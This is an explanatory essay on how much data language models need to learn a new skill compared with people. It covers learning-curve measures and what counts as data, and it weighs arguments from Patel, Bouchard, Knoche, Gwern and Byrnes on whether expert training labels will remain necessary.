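# How much data language models need to learn a new skill, compared with people

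## What data efficiency means and how it is measured

A language model is a computer program that learns from examples of text to predict what comes next, which enables it to answer questions, write code and draft documents. Its data efficiency, which some sources call sample efficiency, is how little data it needs to reach a stated level of performance. Models are usually compared with people. A new paralegal can learn a court's formatting rules from a few old filings and some corrections, while companies that want a model to do specialised work often pay professionals to write answers, demonstrations and marking schemes for it. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), describes job listings for lawyers to write realistic securities filings and for specialists to turn legacy documents into polished Word files. He says the industry that supplies such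 material has revenue of billions of dollars a year. People disagree about whether teaching models new skills will continue to require this spending, and the two sides often count different things.

### How a model learns

Language models process text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts. Small research models have one or two billion parameters, and the largest commercial models probably have several trillion. The parameters start at random values. The first and largest stage of training is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text in general.

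A pretrained model can then learn a new task in several ways. Fine-tuning continues its training on examples of that one task. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that this changes the model's parameters. In in-context learning, the user puts instructions or examples into the prompt, and the model uses them while they are there, without changing its parameters. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own attempts, and a checker or grader scores each complete attempt, called a rollout. When a program can check the outcome, such as the final answer to a mathematics problem, researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The survey credits the Chinese company DeepSeek's use of reinforcement learning with reducing the amount of supervised data needed for training.

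### Learning curves and their summaries

A learning curve plots performance against the number of examples, attempts or practice opportunities. Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, give the machine-learning version exactly. Draw a training set $S_n$ of $n$ examples from a problem $P$, train the algorithm $A$ on it, and write $R(A(S_n))$ for the expected error on new cases from the same problem. A single training set may be a lucky one, so average over many:

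$$\bar{R}_n(A) = \mathbb{E}_{S_n \sim P^n}\, R(A(S_n))$$

The learning curve is $\bar{R}_n$ plotted against $n$.

Viering and Loog trace the learning curve to the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus, who in 1885 reported how many repetitions a person needed to memorise lists of meaningless syllables. Later studies of industrial productivity followed workers who repeated the same job. Both kinds of study measure performance on material the learner has already practised, whereas a model's learning curve normally measures performance on new cases. Putting such human results on the same chart as a model's therefore gives the person an easier test, unless the person is also tested on new cases.

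Three summaries of a curve are common. Examples to threshold is the number of task-specific examples a learner needs to reach a fixed score. Slope is the rate of improvement with more data: either points gained per step along the axis or, where the error follows a power law $an^{-b}+c$, the exponent $b$ (with $c$ the error that no amount of data removes). Area under the curve is the average performance over a range of dataset sizes. Here are two invented learners, with success rates in per cent:

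| Examples | 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learner A | 60 | 70 | 78 | 84 |
| Learner B | 20 | 40 | 75 | 95 |

Learner B has the steeper slope, gaining 75 points to A's 24. At a threshold of 70%, A is more data-efficient, because it needs 10 examples and B needs between 10 and 100. Only B reaches a threshold of 90%. The area under the curve depends on the scale of the horizontal axis. If the four columns have equal weight, roughly as they do on a logarithmic axis, A averages 73 and B 57.5. On a linear axis, where the stretch from 100 to 1,000 examples takes up nine-tenths of the width, B averages 82.0 and A 80.2.

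Crossings like this are common. Viering and Loog cite a comparison in which the curves of two standard algorithms crossed on 15 of 36 datasets. Taylor and Stone (2009), in *Transfer Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains*, warn that a threshold can be arbitrary and that a method may win on one measure and lose on another. They also describe the jumpstart, which is the improvement in a learner's initial performance on a new task from having learned something else before. Nearly all of Learner A's advantage is in its initial performance.

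The vertical scale also affects which gains look larger. Studies of human practice often use log odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$ for a success rate $p$. On that scale, going from 90% to 95% is a larger gain (0.75) than going from 50% to 60% (0.41).

Je and Raffel (2025), in *Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, use two of these summaries side by side. Informally, they define a task's data efficiency as the number of labelled examples required to reach a desired level. For calculation they use the area:

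$$\mathrm{AUC}_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=0}^{N} f_k(n)$$

Here $N$ is 5,000 examples and $f_k(n)$ is accuracy on task $k$ after fine-tuning on $n$ of them, rescaled so that 0 is the score with no examples and 1 is the best attainable score. The formula weights every $n$ equally, but the reported figures use a logarithmic scale for $n$ because most of the change in accuracy comes at small $n$.

Because of the rescaling, a model can do well on a task and still get a low area. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, the model starts at 85% and ends at 90%, but the area is 0.165, the lowest of the 30 tasks tested. On a puzzle about the order of events, the model goes from 25% to 100%, and the area is 0.770, the highest. A low area means that the improvement comes late, not that the model is bad at the task.

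*From Data to Knowledge* (2025) counts how often each fact occurs in a training corpus and checks which models have learned it. Larger models outperform smaller ones by more on rare facts than on common ones, so a test made up of common facts would hide most of the difference in data efficiency.

### What counts as data

The choice of summary can reverse a close ranking, but the choice of what to count can change a comparison between people and models by a factor of thousands. Taylor and Stone faced this second choice in reinforcement learning, where an agent that had practised one task went on to learn another. Researchers can add the earlier practice to the total or count only the new task. Chollet (2019) argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that a measure of how efficiently a system acquires skills has to control for both its prior knowledge and its experience, because a developer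 with unlimited amounts of either can reach any level of performance on a given task.

One example of a narrow skill is turning the text of a legal motion into a filing that meets a particular court's rules on margins, captions, citations and attachments. The lifetime totals below are Patel's estimates, and the other counts are invented for illustration.

| What one counts | Person | Model |
|---|---|---|
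| Everything since birth or random initialisation | About 200 million tokens of language by adulthood | Tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens |
| Marginal data for the new skill | 3 old filings studied, 5 drafts corrected by a supervisor | 200 practice filings, each with an expert's checklist, and 500 attempts at each |
| Data seen during the task | The court's rules and one earlier filing | The same rules and the same filing, in the prompt |

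For the same model and person, the ratio of data used depends on what is counted. In total, the model has used at least 50,000 times as much language as the person, and perhaps a million times as much. Counting only the additional data used to learn the skill, the model used 25 times as many filings (200 against 8) and 20,000 times as many attempts (100,000 against 5). During the task itself, both use the same amount.

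One difficulty with the lifetime count is deciding what to include for the person. Patel accepts that sight, sound and the other senses might bring the human total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens, which would cut the ratio to between about a hundred and ten thousand. But he argues that people born blind or deaf miss much of this input and are no less intelligent. Others would also count evolution as part of the human's data. Patel replies that the genome holds about 3 gigabytes, far less than the terabytes of parameters in a large model.

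Counting only what the learner sees during the task has the opposite problem, because it doesn't distinguish a model that has already read ten thousand legal filings from one that has read none. Chollet proposes testing only on tasks that need no knowledge beyond what humans are born with. That works for abstract puzzles but not for legal filings, which require acquired knowledge throughout.

Marginal data is the most useful count for anyone estimating the cost of adding a skill, since a developer pays for pretraining once and spreads that expense over every later use. Patel also thinks the case against current models is strongest on this count, because an educated person does not need a hundred professors to learn one more programming language. But the count can mislead because it leaves out what the learner already knew. A model whose pretraining text included the court's old filings will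 seem to learn from very little, as will a paralegal who has just moved from a neighbouring court.

Researchers have also measured marginal data in law, though for simpler work. Je and Raffel fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a model with 8 billion parameters, to recognise sentences in legal opinions that overrule an earlier decision. It scored 82% with no examples and 97% after fine-tuning on at most 1,920 labelled sentences. That number is an upper limit on how many it needed, and it might have made most of the improvement with far fewer. Researchers usually estimate this by fitting a curve to a model's scores at different amounts of training data.

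Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) counts marginal data more narrowly. It includes only the real-world data that an AI system needs to learn a job, not training material that the AI generates for itself. This method would presumably exclude the 100,000 attempts in the table but include the 200 checklists. It is useful for measuring how much data people have to supply, but not how well the algorithm learns.

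### Tasks, labels, rollouts and training passes

Marginal data covers four separate quantities, and the word "examples" can refer to any of them. Distinct tasks are the different problems in the training set, which in the table are 200 filings. Expert labels are task-specific inputs from a skilled person, which can be answers, demonstrations, grading rubrics or practice environments. The table also has 200 of these, but if a lawyer had written one checklist good enough for every filing, there would be only one label for the 200 tasks. Rollouts are the model's own attempts. Training passes are the number of times a training run goes through the same material.

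An experiment by Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, shows how much these can differ. They ran reinforcement learning on a small model already specialised in mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, using one problem with one known answer. The model's score on MATH500, a standard set of test problems, rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same score it reached when trained on 1,209 problems.

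Training on a single problem uses about as few labels as possible, but it didn't reduce the number of rollouts, or attempts, per training step. The researchers filled each batch with 128 copies of the problem and drew 8 responses to each copy, for 1,024 rollouts per step, the same as for a batch of 128 different problems. The model began to overfit the problem only after about 1,400 to 1,800 steps, depending on which problem they had picked, or roughly 1.4 to 1.8 million rollouts.

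Ordinary fine-tuning uses no rollouts, because the dataset supplies every correct answer and the model only has to imitate it. The model may still see each example many times. In Je and Raffel's set-up, a run could last 500 steps with 32 examples in each, so the model could go through a training set of 50 examples up to 320 times, although they ended a run early if it stopped improving.

Reinforcement learning can use many attempts in place of many labels because a checker is reusable. Once someone has supplied the right answer, a program can score a million attempts against it without taking more of an expert's time. But each score carries little information. Wang and colleagues gave a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, which is at most one bit per attempt. The algorithm learns by comparing attempts at the same problem, so it has nothing to compare if every attempt fails.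 The two problems that helped least in their tests were ones on which the model rarely earned any reward. One correction from a supervisor, such as "the certificate of service goes on its own page", gives more information than a string of zeros, which is part of why a person can learn from only five drafts.

The label in the single-problem result, though, seems to have taught the model very little mathematics. One problem that worked well asks for a wind speed. Its official answer is 12.8, but the more precise value is 12.7, which the untrained model already gave in 57.8% of samples. Wang and colleagues found that much of the gain from some problems, and a large part of the gain from the full dataset, may come from the model learning to present its answers in the expected format. Training that encouraged more varied outputs, with no reward for correctness, still added 27.4 points. Pretraining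 had apparently supplied most of the ability. This kind of training could not teach a model a court's unpublished preferences about captions, because no number of attempts will reveal a rule that neither the model nor the checker contains.

### The forecast

The forecast at issue is this: for a new narrow task, no expert will need to produce training labels.

"New" means that nobody has already made labels for that task and trained the model on them. Labels for other tasks are allowed in any quantity, so the forecast could be true even after enormous spending on expert work. "Need" means needed to reach the standard of a competent practitioner, so the forecast could still be true if a company kept buying labels because they are cheap or save computing time. "Produce" excludes material that exists for other reasons, such as the court's published rules and its archive of old filings. It includes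 a worked example that a lawyer writes for the prompt, since the lawyer does the same work whether or not the model's parameters change. Expert testing of the finished model doesn't count unless the developer trains the model further on the results.

Recordings of people at work are a difficult case because the workers make no special effort, but the recordings are demonstrations, which are expert labels. Forethought expects AI systems eventually to match or exceed human data efficiency, after a period in which AI speeds up AI research, but still to need real-world data for real-world jobs. In its illustration, 1,000 people in each occupation record their screens and wear head-mounted cameras, and after four months the AI has about 300 years of experience. The forecast fails in this scenario because the models still need expert labels, even though they learn as well as people do. The paralegal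 also needed five corrected drafts, so human-level data efficiency would not be enough for the forecast to come true unless existing documents and the model's own practice could replace the supervisor.

On a learning curve that plots performance against the number of expert labels, the forecast is that a model will reach the threshold with zero labels. The curve does not count rollouts, which are the model's own attempts at the task, so a model that taught itself court formatting in ten million attempts, using a checker that no expert had built, would fulfill the forecast.

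The weaker claim is that new tasks will need fewer labels than they do now. A drop from 200 checklists to 10 would confirm this claim but would not fulfil the forecast, because somebody would still have to find a lawyer, explain the job and check the work for every new skill. The labelling industry might not shrink either. If labels per task fell from 200 to 10 while the number of tasks companies wanted to teach rose from 1,000 to 50,000, the total would rise from 200,000 labels to 500,000.

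## The case that each new task will keep needing expert labels

Dwarkesh Patel thinks models trained by anything like today's methods will keep needing experts. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026), he argues that language models have improved mainly because developers gave them more and better data, and he doubts that the models have become much better at learning from a given amount. He says each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, who write example answers and rubrics and explain their reasoning.

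Part of Patel's evidence is how quickly competitors catch up. The research group Epoch AI had reported that open models, whose weights anyone can download, were only four months behind the best closed ones. Patel reasons that a competitor can copy data by querying a rival's public model and training on the answers, but can't copy architecture or training tricks that way, so catching up would take longer if those mattered most. This is suggestive at best, because training tricks can spread in other ways. Six months earlier, in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), Patel had named talent poaching, rumours and reverse engineering as possible reasons why no lab keeps a lead, and all three spread training tricks as well as data.

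### Why reinforcement learning would still need experts

Reinforcement learning is the obvious candidate to replace expert labels. Patel describes it as a way of generating good data from the model's own attempts, which works only if some of those attempts succeed.

Suppose a model has a one-in-a-million chance of completing a task on each attempt. In 1,000 attempts, its chance of succeeding even once is about 0.1%. If expert demonstrations first raise its success rate to 1%, it will almost certainly succeed at least once in 1,000 attempts. Patel concludes that developers need enormous numbers of demonstrations "in every single field and skill".

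The mechanism is right, but the conclusion follows only if learning one field does little to raise the success rate in the next. If demonstrations in contract law also raised the success rate on court filings from one in a million to one in a hundred, reinforcement learning could raise it further without a second group of experts.

Patel doubts this because of what the labs buy. His December essay describes a supply chain of companies that build practice environments for web browsers and Excel, although people don't have to rehearse every program they might use. A lab that expected its models to learn on the job soon would have little reason to pay for this, and a lab that only wanted to automate AI research wouldn't need to teach its models PowerPoint. But labs also have customers who want spreadsheets and slides now, so their purchases are weak evidence about what they expect models to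 need in a few years.

### A hundred professors for one programming language

The argument from marginal data bears most directly on the forecast. According to Patel, an educated person can learn another programming language without a hundred professors, but even a pretrained model needs them. A student might do a textbook exercise once or twice, while GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that compares a model's attempts at the same problem, uses hundreds or thousands of attempts per problem.

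The hundred professors are weak evidence for the forecast, which depends on how many experts the model needs, not how many a company hires. A company might hire a hundred because fifty would have produced a slightly worse model. It might also want one model to serve thousands of firms with different house styles, whereas a new employee has to learn only one. Patel doesn't show what score the model would have reached with the work of ten experts, or of one. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, training on one problem worked as well as training on 1,209, so developers can use far more data than a model needs, at least where pretraining has already supplied most of the ability.

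### The lifetime comparison and the objections to it

Patel estimates the human total by assuming that a person hears or reads about 2,000 words an hour. Sixteen waking hours a day for 18 years is about 105,000 hours, which gives 210 million words, compared with at least 10 trillion tokens for a frontier model.

Patel responds to the claim that evolution did the pretraining for people by arguing that the genome is far too small to hold a model's weights. This rules out the idea that babies are born with something like trained weights. His figure of 3 gigabytes for the genome is generous, because three billion base pairs at two bits each come to about 0.75 gigabytes, and only 1–2% of the genome codes for proteins.

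Despite this reply, evolution may still have saved people a lot of data, because a short set of instructions can make a learner much faster. Patel accepts this, and suggests that evolution found good hyperparameters (the settings that control how learning proceeds) and good loss functions (the measures of error that learning reduces). If so, whatever evolution contributed to human efficiency fits into less than 3 gigabytes, and AI researchers might find an equivalent. The small genome therefore supports the lifetime comparison, but also gives some reason to doubt that the gap is permanent.

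Patel points out that blind and deaf people are no less intelligent than others. This is a good argument against the idea that the volume of sensory data makes people intelligent, since vision probably accounts for most of that volume and people blind from birth do without it. He adds that deaf people who communicate only by signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words.

The example of blind children is weaker evidence against the view that some physical experience is necessary. Blind children still handle objects, ask questions and find out what happens when they drop a cup. Their learning shows that people can do without sight, but not that they could do without every sense and learn from text alone.

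Both replies defend the lifetime count, but the forecast hardly depends on it. If a child's true total were trillions of tokens, the paralegal would still learn the court's rules from five corrected drafts, and the model would still need just as many checklists. Patel argues similarly that even if evolution explained all the data needed for pretraining, it wouldn't explain why each additional skill takes so much data afterwards. He also calculates that even infinitely many parameters would cut the data needed in pretraining only about tenfold, so he doesn't expect larger models to close the gap.

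### Driving and StarCraft

Two popular comparisons seem to avoid the problem of counting by looking at a single skill. Patel says that a teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Even counting the teenager's 16 years of earlier physical experience, he says, Waymo and Tesla have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data for their self-driving cars. Sixteen years of waking life is about 93,000 hours, so the cars would have needed at least 90 million to 900 million hours.

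A self-driving car has to be safer than a teenager who has just learned to drive, though. New drivers crash fairly often, and a company couldn't sell a car that did the same. The failures left to fix are rare, so it takes a great deal of driving to encounter enough of them. The network that steers must also run on a computer inside the car, which limits its size, and smaller networks generally need more data.

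These points narrow the gap but don't close it. If driving lessons work so well because learners have 16 years of general experience, a company could in principle give a network broad experience of other kinds and then 20 hours of lessons. No company is known to have produced a competent driver that way. Patel gives a similar example from robotics. A person can learn to operate a robot arm by remote control within hours, so the hardware is good enough for useful work, but models trained on millions of hours of recorded demonstrations still can't do complex, open-ended jobs with it.

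The other comparison concerns StarCraft II, a video game in which players build up an economy and an army in real time. In 2019 the AI company DeepMind built AlphaStar, which reached Grandmaster, the game's highest league. Yarrow Bouchard (2025), in *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling*, says this took 60,000 years of play against copies of itself. She deliberately overestimates the human figure by imagining a professional who has played 16 hours a day from birth to the age of 35. That is 23 years of continuous play, so AlphaStar needed more than 2,500 times as much play as the professional.

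Neither number holds up. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues report training 12 agents for 44 days. For each agent, the system processed about 50,000 steps a second and used each step twice, so about 25,000 were new. Each step covered about 0.37 seconds of game time, which gives about 1,100 years of play per agent. For an earlier version of AlphaStar, bit-tech quotes DeepMind's figure of up to 200 years per agent.

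Thompson, Blair and colleagues (2013) say in *Video Game Telemetry as a Critical Tool in the Study of Complex Skill Learning* that professional players practise six to nine hours a day, six days a week, and often have a decade or more of experience with such games. Ten years at that rate is roughly two to three years of continuous play. The ratios below use 2.7 years.

| What one counts for AlphaStar | Years of play | Ratio to a professional |
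|---|---|---|
| One agent, earlier version | Up to 200 | Up to about 75 |
| One agent, final version | About 1,100 | About 400 |
| All 12 agents, final version | About 13,000 | About 5,000 |
| Bouchard's figure | 60,000 | About 22,000 |

Bouchard's ratio of 2,500 falls within the range for the final version because both of her inputs are too high. The gap is real, but it is between a practised person and a network that started from random weights. AlphaStar had 139 million parameters, about a tenth as many as a small language model has today, and had not been trained on any other game or any text. The 3,360 players whom Thompson and colleagues studied had already played the original StarCraft for about four years on average. *Robustness of performance during domain change in an esport* also reports that skill transfers strongly between the game's three races, which have entirely different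 units and mechanics. The ratio is therefore weak evidence of how much data a pretrained model needs to learn one more skill.

AlphaStar is better evidence for Patel's claim that reinforcement learning needs a starting point. Before any self-play, Vinyals and colleagues trained it to imitate 971,000 recorded games, or about 18 years of play if each game lasts ten minutes. Imitation alone put it above 84% of ranked players. In a smaller experiment, an agent that learned without human data reached a rating of 149, below the 418 of the easiest computer opponent supplied with the game. An agent that used human data reached 1,540.

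But those 971,000 games came from a public archive of ordinary matches and were not recorded for AlphaStar, so it learned from experts without needing any expert labels in the forecast's sense.

### Tasks without an archive

Bouchard's argument is better for the many skills that have no such archive. Almost no recordings or transcripts of psychotherapy exist, because sessions are private, and even professors of clinical psychology have trouble finding examples to show their students. Business and government negotiations also happen in private. A factory may use a tool that hardly anyone has filmed. Either somebody has to produce data for these skills, or the model has to learn them from very little.

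Bouchard adds that the skills a task requires can change. Some leading StarCraft players have conjectured that AlphaStar's win rate levelled off because the same few Grandmasters kept playing against it and learned how to beat it. DeepMind's evaluation can't settle this because AlphaStar played under anonymous accounts, and Vinyals and colleagues say they did not directly measure how it would fare under repeated play. Even if the players are wrong, a task that changes may need new labels. If a court changes its formatting rules every January, a model that needs new checklists for each set of rules will need them every year.

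She believes no known method will let models learn from as little data as people do. She says data efficiency has improved over the past decade, but far too slowly to close the gap within the next one. She puts the chance of artificial general intelligence by the end of 2032 below one in a thousand. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* (2025) lists data efficiency and generalisation among six problems on which language models have made no progress.

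Some of her supporting claims have not held up. She cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that improving a model by about one GPT generation through reinforcement learning alone would take a million times the computing used to train the 2025 model Grok 4, and five years of the world's electricity. He assumes that the method won't become more efficient, and models have since improved a great deal without any such increase in computing. She also wrote that language models had never produced a correct and novel idea in any academic field, but AI systems have since solved famous open problems in mathematics.

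The argument about missing data still holds despite these failures. Mathematicians have published their proofs for centuries, and a computer can check a formal proof, but psychotherapy has neither a comparable published record nor an automatic check. Bouchard hasn't shown that researchers will fail to find a better method, and others who share much of her diagnosis are less pessimistic. In his December essay, Patel guessed that in another five to ten years models might learn on the job as well as people do. Unlike Bouchard's case for expert labels, which has no clear time limit, his may apply only until then.

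### Why labels might not hold back automation

Patel concedes that inefficient training can still be very profitable. Nobody would pay to train a person who had to read every public code repository on GitHub to become a competent programmer, and who could then work on only one project at a time. But a developer can train a model this way once and spread the cost over billions of sessions.

Suppose, as an invented example, that teaching a model one skill takes 300 experts, each working 100 hours at $100 an hour. The labels would cost $3 million, or 0.3 cents per use if people use the skill a billion times. If each use saves $5 after the cost of running the model, the labels pay for themselves after 600,000 uses. The model would still need expert labels, but getting them would barely slow the automation of common tasks.

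Forethought takes a similar view of AI progress as a whole. Once AI systems are as good as people, developers will no longer be able to improve them just by collecting more human data, and each further step might take 50% longer. But every step would be slowed by the same proportion, so progress could still accelerate.

Training a model for a task is harder to justify when only one workplace needs it. Patel's December essay describes a dinner at which a biologist said she had recently been looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that image classification is a textbook problem and that "we could easily train for that." Patel doesn't dispute this, but he objects that the training would suit only the way one laboratory prepares its slides, and that the biologist has many other small tasks, each of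 which would need its own training. He agrees that developers should build in skill with browsers and terminals, which everyone uses, but thinks people underrate how much of most jobs is specific to one company or one day. He would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than in 2026.

If the biologist classifies 2,000 dots a year and the model saves $5 on each, a laboratory that wants to recover the cost within a year can spend up to $10,000 on training. That buys 100 hours of an expert's time, with nothing left for engineers or computing. A task like this is worth automating only if the model can learn it from a few hours of the biologist's corrections, so the number of labels the model needs matters far more than it does for skills that millions of people use.

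## The case that expert labels will become unnecessary

If a model could learn to classify the biologist's dots from an afternoon of corrections, Patel's experts would have much less work, and if it needed no corrections, the forecast would come true. People who expect such models make two arguments, which rest on mostly different evidence. The first is that people seem to learn faster mainly because they start with more knowledge and a larger network, so the gap should shrink as models grow. The second is that the brain has a better learning algorithm, and that a person or an AI system will find one at least as good.

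### Starting knowledge and size

In *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap* (2026), an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, Samuel Knoche bases his argument on knowledge and size. How much data a learner needs depends largely on its prior, or what it already expects the answer to look like. A learner that considers a million equally likely rules for placing a caption needs about 20 yes-or-no answers to find the right one, because each answer can at best halve the list and $2^{20}$ is about a million. A learner that starts with only four candidates needs two answers, even with the same method of elimination.

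AlphaStar had no such head start, and people lose much of theirs when experimenters disguise a video game so that earlier experience no longer helps. A model that starts with good representations often learns quickly. Knoche points out that a frontier model can use an unfamiliar programming interface after reading the documentation once and pick up a codebase's local conventions within a session.

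But pretrained models already know a great deal, and companies still buy labels for many new skills. Knoche's explanation is that internet text has been plentiful, so developers have had little reason to get more out of each example. This explains why developers use so much data, but it doesn't show that they could manage with less.

Knoche also tries to shrink the lifetime gap by counting what children see. Each optic nerve has about a million fibres, each carrying roughly 10 bits a second, and the second eye adds perhaps 20% more. Over the 200 million seconds that a child is awake before the age of 12, that comes to $2.4 \times 10^{15}$ bits. A corpus of 40 trillion tokens, at 4 bits per token, holds $1.6 \times 10^{14}$ bits, so the child has received about 15 times as much information.

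At the same 4 bits per token, the child's visual input is equivalent to 600 trillion tokens, whereas Patel allowed at most hundreds of billions for all the senses. The estimates differ so much because nobody agrees on how to discount repetition. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern calls the raw bit rate meaningless because most of what reaches the eye is predictable, as when someone sits in a room looking at a screen. Knoche's figure doesn't discount repetition over longer periods. This and the evidence from blind people make the sensory count the weakest part of the essay.

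A simpler argument is that people need less data because their brains are larger than current models. The brain has about 150 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons. Knoche compares this with a rumoured 10 trillion parameters for Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which makes the brain 15 times as large if one synapse counts as one parameter. Larger models generally need less data to reach a given level of error. A developer with a limited computing budget does best with a moderately sized model and a lot of text, but an animal has only its lifetime to gather data, so it benefits from a very large network.

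Cars are at the other extreme. Tesla's Hardware 4 computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for 32 billion parameters at 4 bits each, or about one for every 4,700 synapses in a human driver's brain. Knoche thinks that this low parameter count is probably a major reason self-driving systems need so many miles of training, and that better hardware may help more than further driving.

If Patel is right that extra parameters can reduce the data needed by at most tenfold, the brain's size can't explain the whole gap, because language models are trained on at least 50,000 times as much language as a person encounters in a lifetime. Knoche therefore needs other explanations too, mainly that the brain probably practises in imagination.

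### Using computing in place of data

An AI agent can learn a world model, which predicts the effects of its actions, and try out plans in it. Language models trained by reinforcement learning have no equivalent to practise in. Knoche's best example of what they might gain from one is Dreamer 4, which learned to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft from about 2,500 hours of recorded play, without playing the game during training. In a further test, only 100 of those hours included the players' keyboard and mouse actions, and the system still learned most of what it could predict about the effects of actions when all the hours included them.

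Dreamer 4 is evidence that a model can learn with fewer labels, but it doesn't support the forecast, because contractors recorded those 2,500 hours of Minecraft video as demonstrations. The developers would have needed to use video that people had made for other reasons. If the result held for such video, and for office work, a model could learn mostly from ordinary video and need detailed demonstrations for only 4% of it.

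Extra computing can also make up for some missing text. In synthetic bootstrapped pretraining, developers find pairs of related documents, train a model to write one from the other, and add its output to the training text. Knoche reports that this recovered up to about 60% of the improvement that 20 times as much unique text would have given. The extra computing went into finding the pairs, training the document-writing model and generating the documents.

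Knoche expects that once developers have used up the changes that save both data and computing, needing less data will usually mean computing more per example. That trade is worthwhile where an expert charges hundreds of dollars an hour, but it may not be for the biologist, whose whole training budget was $10,000.

Knoche argues that models could automate many jobs quickly even if they always remain 100 times less data-efficient than people, but doesn't predict that labels will disappear. The essay therefore gives more support to the claim that new tasks will need fewer labels than to the forecast that they will need none.

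### Gwern's enormous models

Gwern's *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, begun in 2024 and published in 2026, takes the argument from size much further. It proposes training models with more than 10 trillion parameters, and possibly more than 100 trillion, on only about 100 million words of varied, carefully filtered text. At 100 trillion parameters, a model would have a million parameters per word, whereas today's developers use several tokens or more per parameter.

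Gwern's argument starts from a phenomenon called grokking. A small network trained on a simple arithmetic problem first memorises the training examples and fails on new ones. If training continues for long enough, the network sometimes begins to solve the new ones too, because it has found a general method that takes up less room in its weights than a list of answers. Gwern thinks ordinary training stops large language models at something like the memorising stage, where they have found the nearest solution that fits the data, and that this solution is full of shortcuts that work on common cases and fail on unusual ones.

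The proposed fix is to alternate between very large and small steps when changing the weights. The large steps would throw the model out of a memorised solution (hence "catapulting"), and the small ones would let it settle into a better one. Gwern thinks this needs an enormous network because a smaller one has too few smooth paths between solutions. The finished model would know fewer facts than current models but generalise more like a person, so it might learn the court's rules from a handful of filings.

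This is speculation, as Gwern says, and nobody has trained such a model. Researchers also dispute whether a network has to memorise before it can generalise, since careful training can lead some networks to general solutions smoothly. Gwern suggests a test on arithmetic that would take little compute. Researchers would set aside the hardest 0.1% of problems and check whether errors on them fall faster with the new method as training scales up. Average scores could mislead, because a model that had memorised many common sums might score higher than one that had nearly learned to add.

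Patel's tenfold limit is a weaker objection to this proposal than to Knoche's. The formula behind it describes models trained in the ordinary way, and Gwern argues that earlier measurements don't apply to such a different kind of training. His argument is a fair objection to treating the formula as proof that catapulting can't work, but it gives no reason to think catapulting does work.

### Byrnes's objections

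Knoche had presented Steven Byrnes, who writes about AI modelled on the brain, as someone who sees the gap between teenage drivers and self-driving cars as a sign of a missing algorithm. Byrnes replied in the comments on the essay. He agreed that it is unfair to compare 30 hours of driving practice with all of Waymo's data, but said that no known general-purpose algorithm could learn to drive in 30 hours, even after the equivalent of 18 years of virtual worlds, videos and books. If one existed, he argued, somebody would have used it, because that would have been much easier than what Waymo and Tesla have done.

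Knoche conceded that a few algorithmic ideas are missing, especially for building world models that carry over to new situations, but he doubted that they are exotic. He gave a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing game-playing agent could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. He said this would not be easy, partly because the model would be too big for a car's computer, needing over 1,000 times the memory of Tesla's current hardware.

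Two years of continuous driving is about 17,500 hours, less than a fifth of the 93,000 hours a teenager has been awake by age 16. Knoche's imagined agent would therefore be more data-efficient than the teenager if all waking hours are counted. But the relevant comparison for labels is driving practice, and the agent would need nearly 600 times the teenager's 30 hours. Even if Knoche is right about cars, a company would have to collect those two years of driving before the agent could learn from them.

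Byrnes also objected to counting imagined practice as data efficiency. The game-playing program AlphaZero trained on about 40 million games against itself. Even if it had needed only 100 games with a real simulator to learn the rules and had simulated the rest internally, he argued, the 40 million would still be an important fact about how it learned. He added that a person replaying a memory pays little attention to anything else at the time, so replay takes the place of new experience.

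Byrnes is right if the question is whether the brain's algorithm is better. That question matters less for expert labels, and he accepts that such tricks are useful to anyone with plenty of computing power and little data. If a model learned court formatting from one old filing and 40 million imagined ones, lawyers would not have to write those 40 million.

Byrnes rejects the idea that the brain is simply an enormous language model, though he grants that it is coherent. His reasons are that the brain keeps learning throughout life, plans with a model of the world, and has circuits that look nothing like a language model's layers. These differences are real, but nobody has measured how much data each of them saves.

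### The missing algorithm

Byrnes accepts much of Patel's diagnosis. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), he estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm have raised training efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. The estimate excludes the switch to the Transformer, the network design that nearly all language models use, and the discovery of good settings for it. He attributes much of the remaining progress to better data, including material that companies buy from experts.

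He checks this against nanochat, a small model that matches the 2019 model GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks and costs about 600 times less to train. He suggests that this reduction plausibly combines a 6-fold saving from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from better learning algorithms, 2.5-fold from software tuned to the hardware, and 8-fold from better data. These are rough guesses, and he says he is no expert in training language models. They also measure the cost of training, not the number of examples a model needs, so they are only indirect evidence that data efficiency is improving slowly.

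Byrnes doesn't think slow progress means a long wait. He thinks the human brain proves that a much better algorithm exists, because people with the same brain design, built from a small genome, learned to farm and to build rockets without anyone adapting the design to either. Whoever discovers that algorithm could build AI that would "not rely on training data for its capabilities" and would need very little computing power. He guesses that a single gaming graphics card might be enough to train it from scratch.

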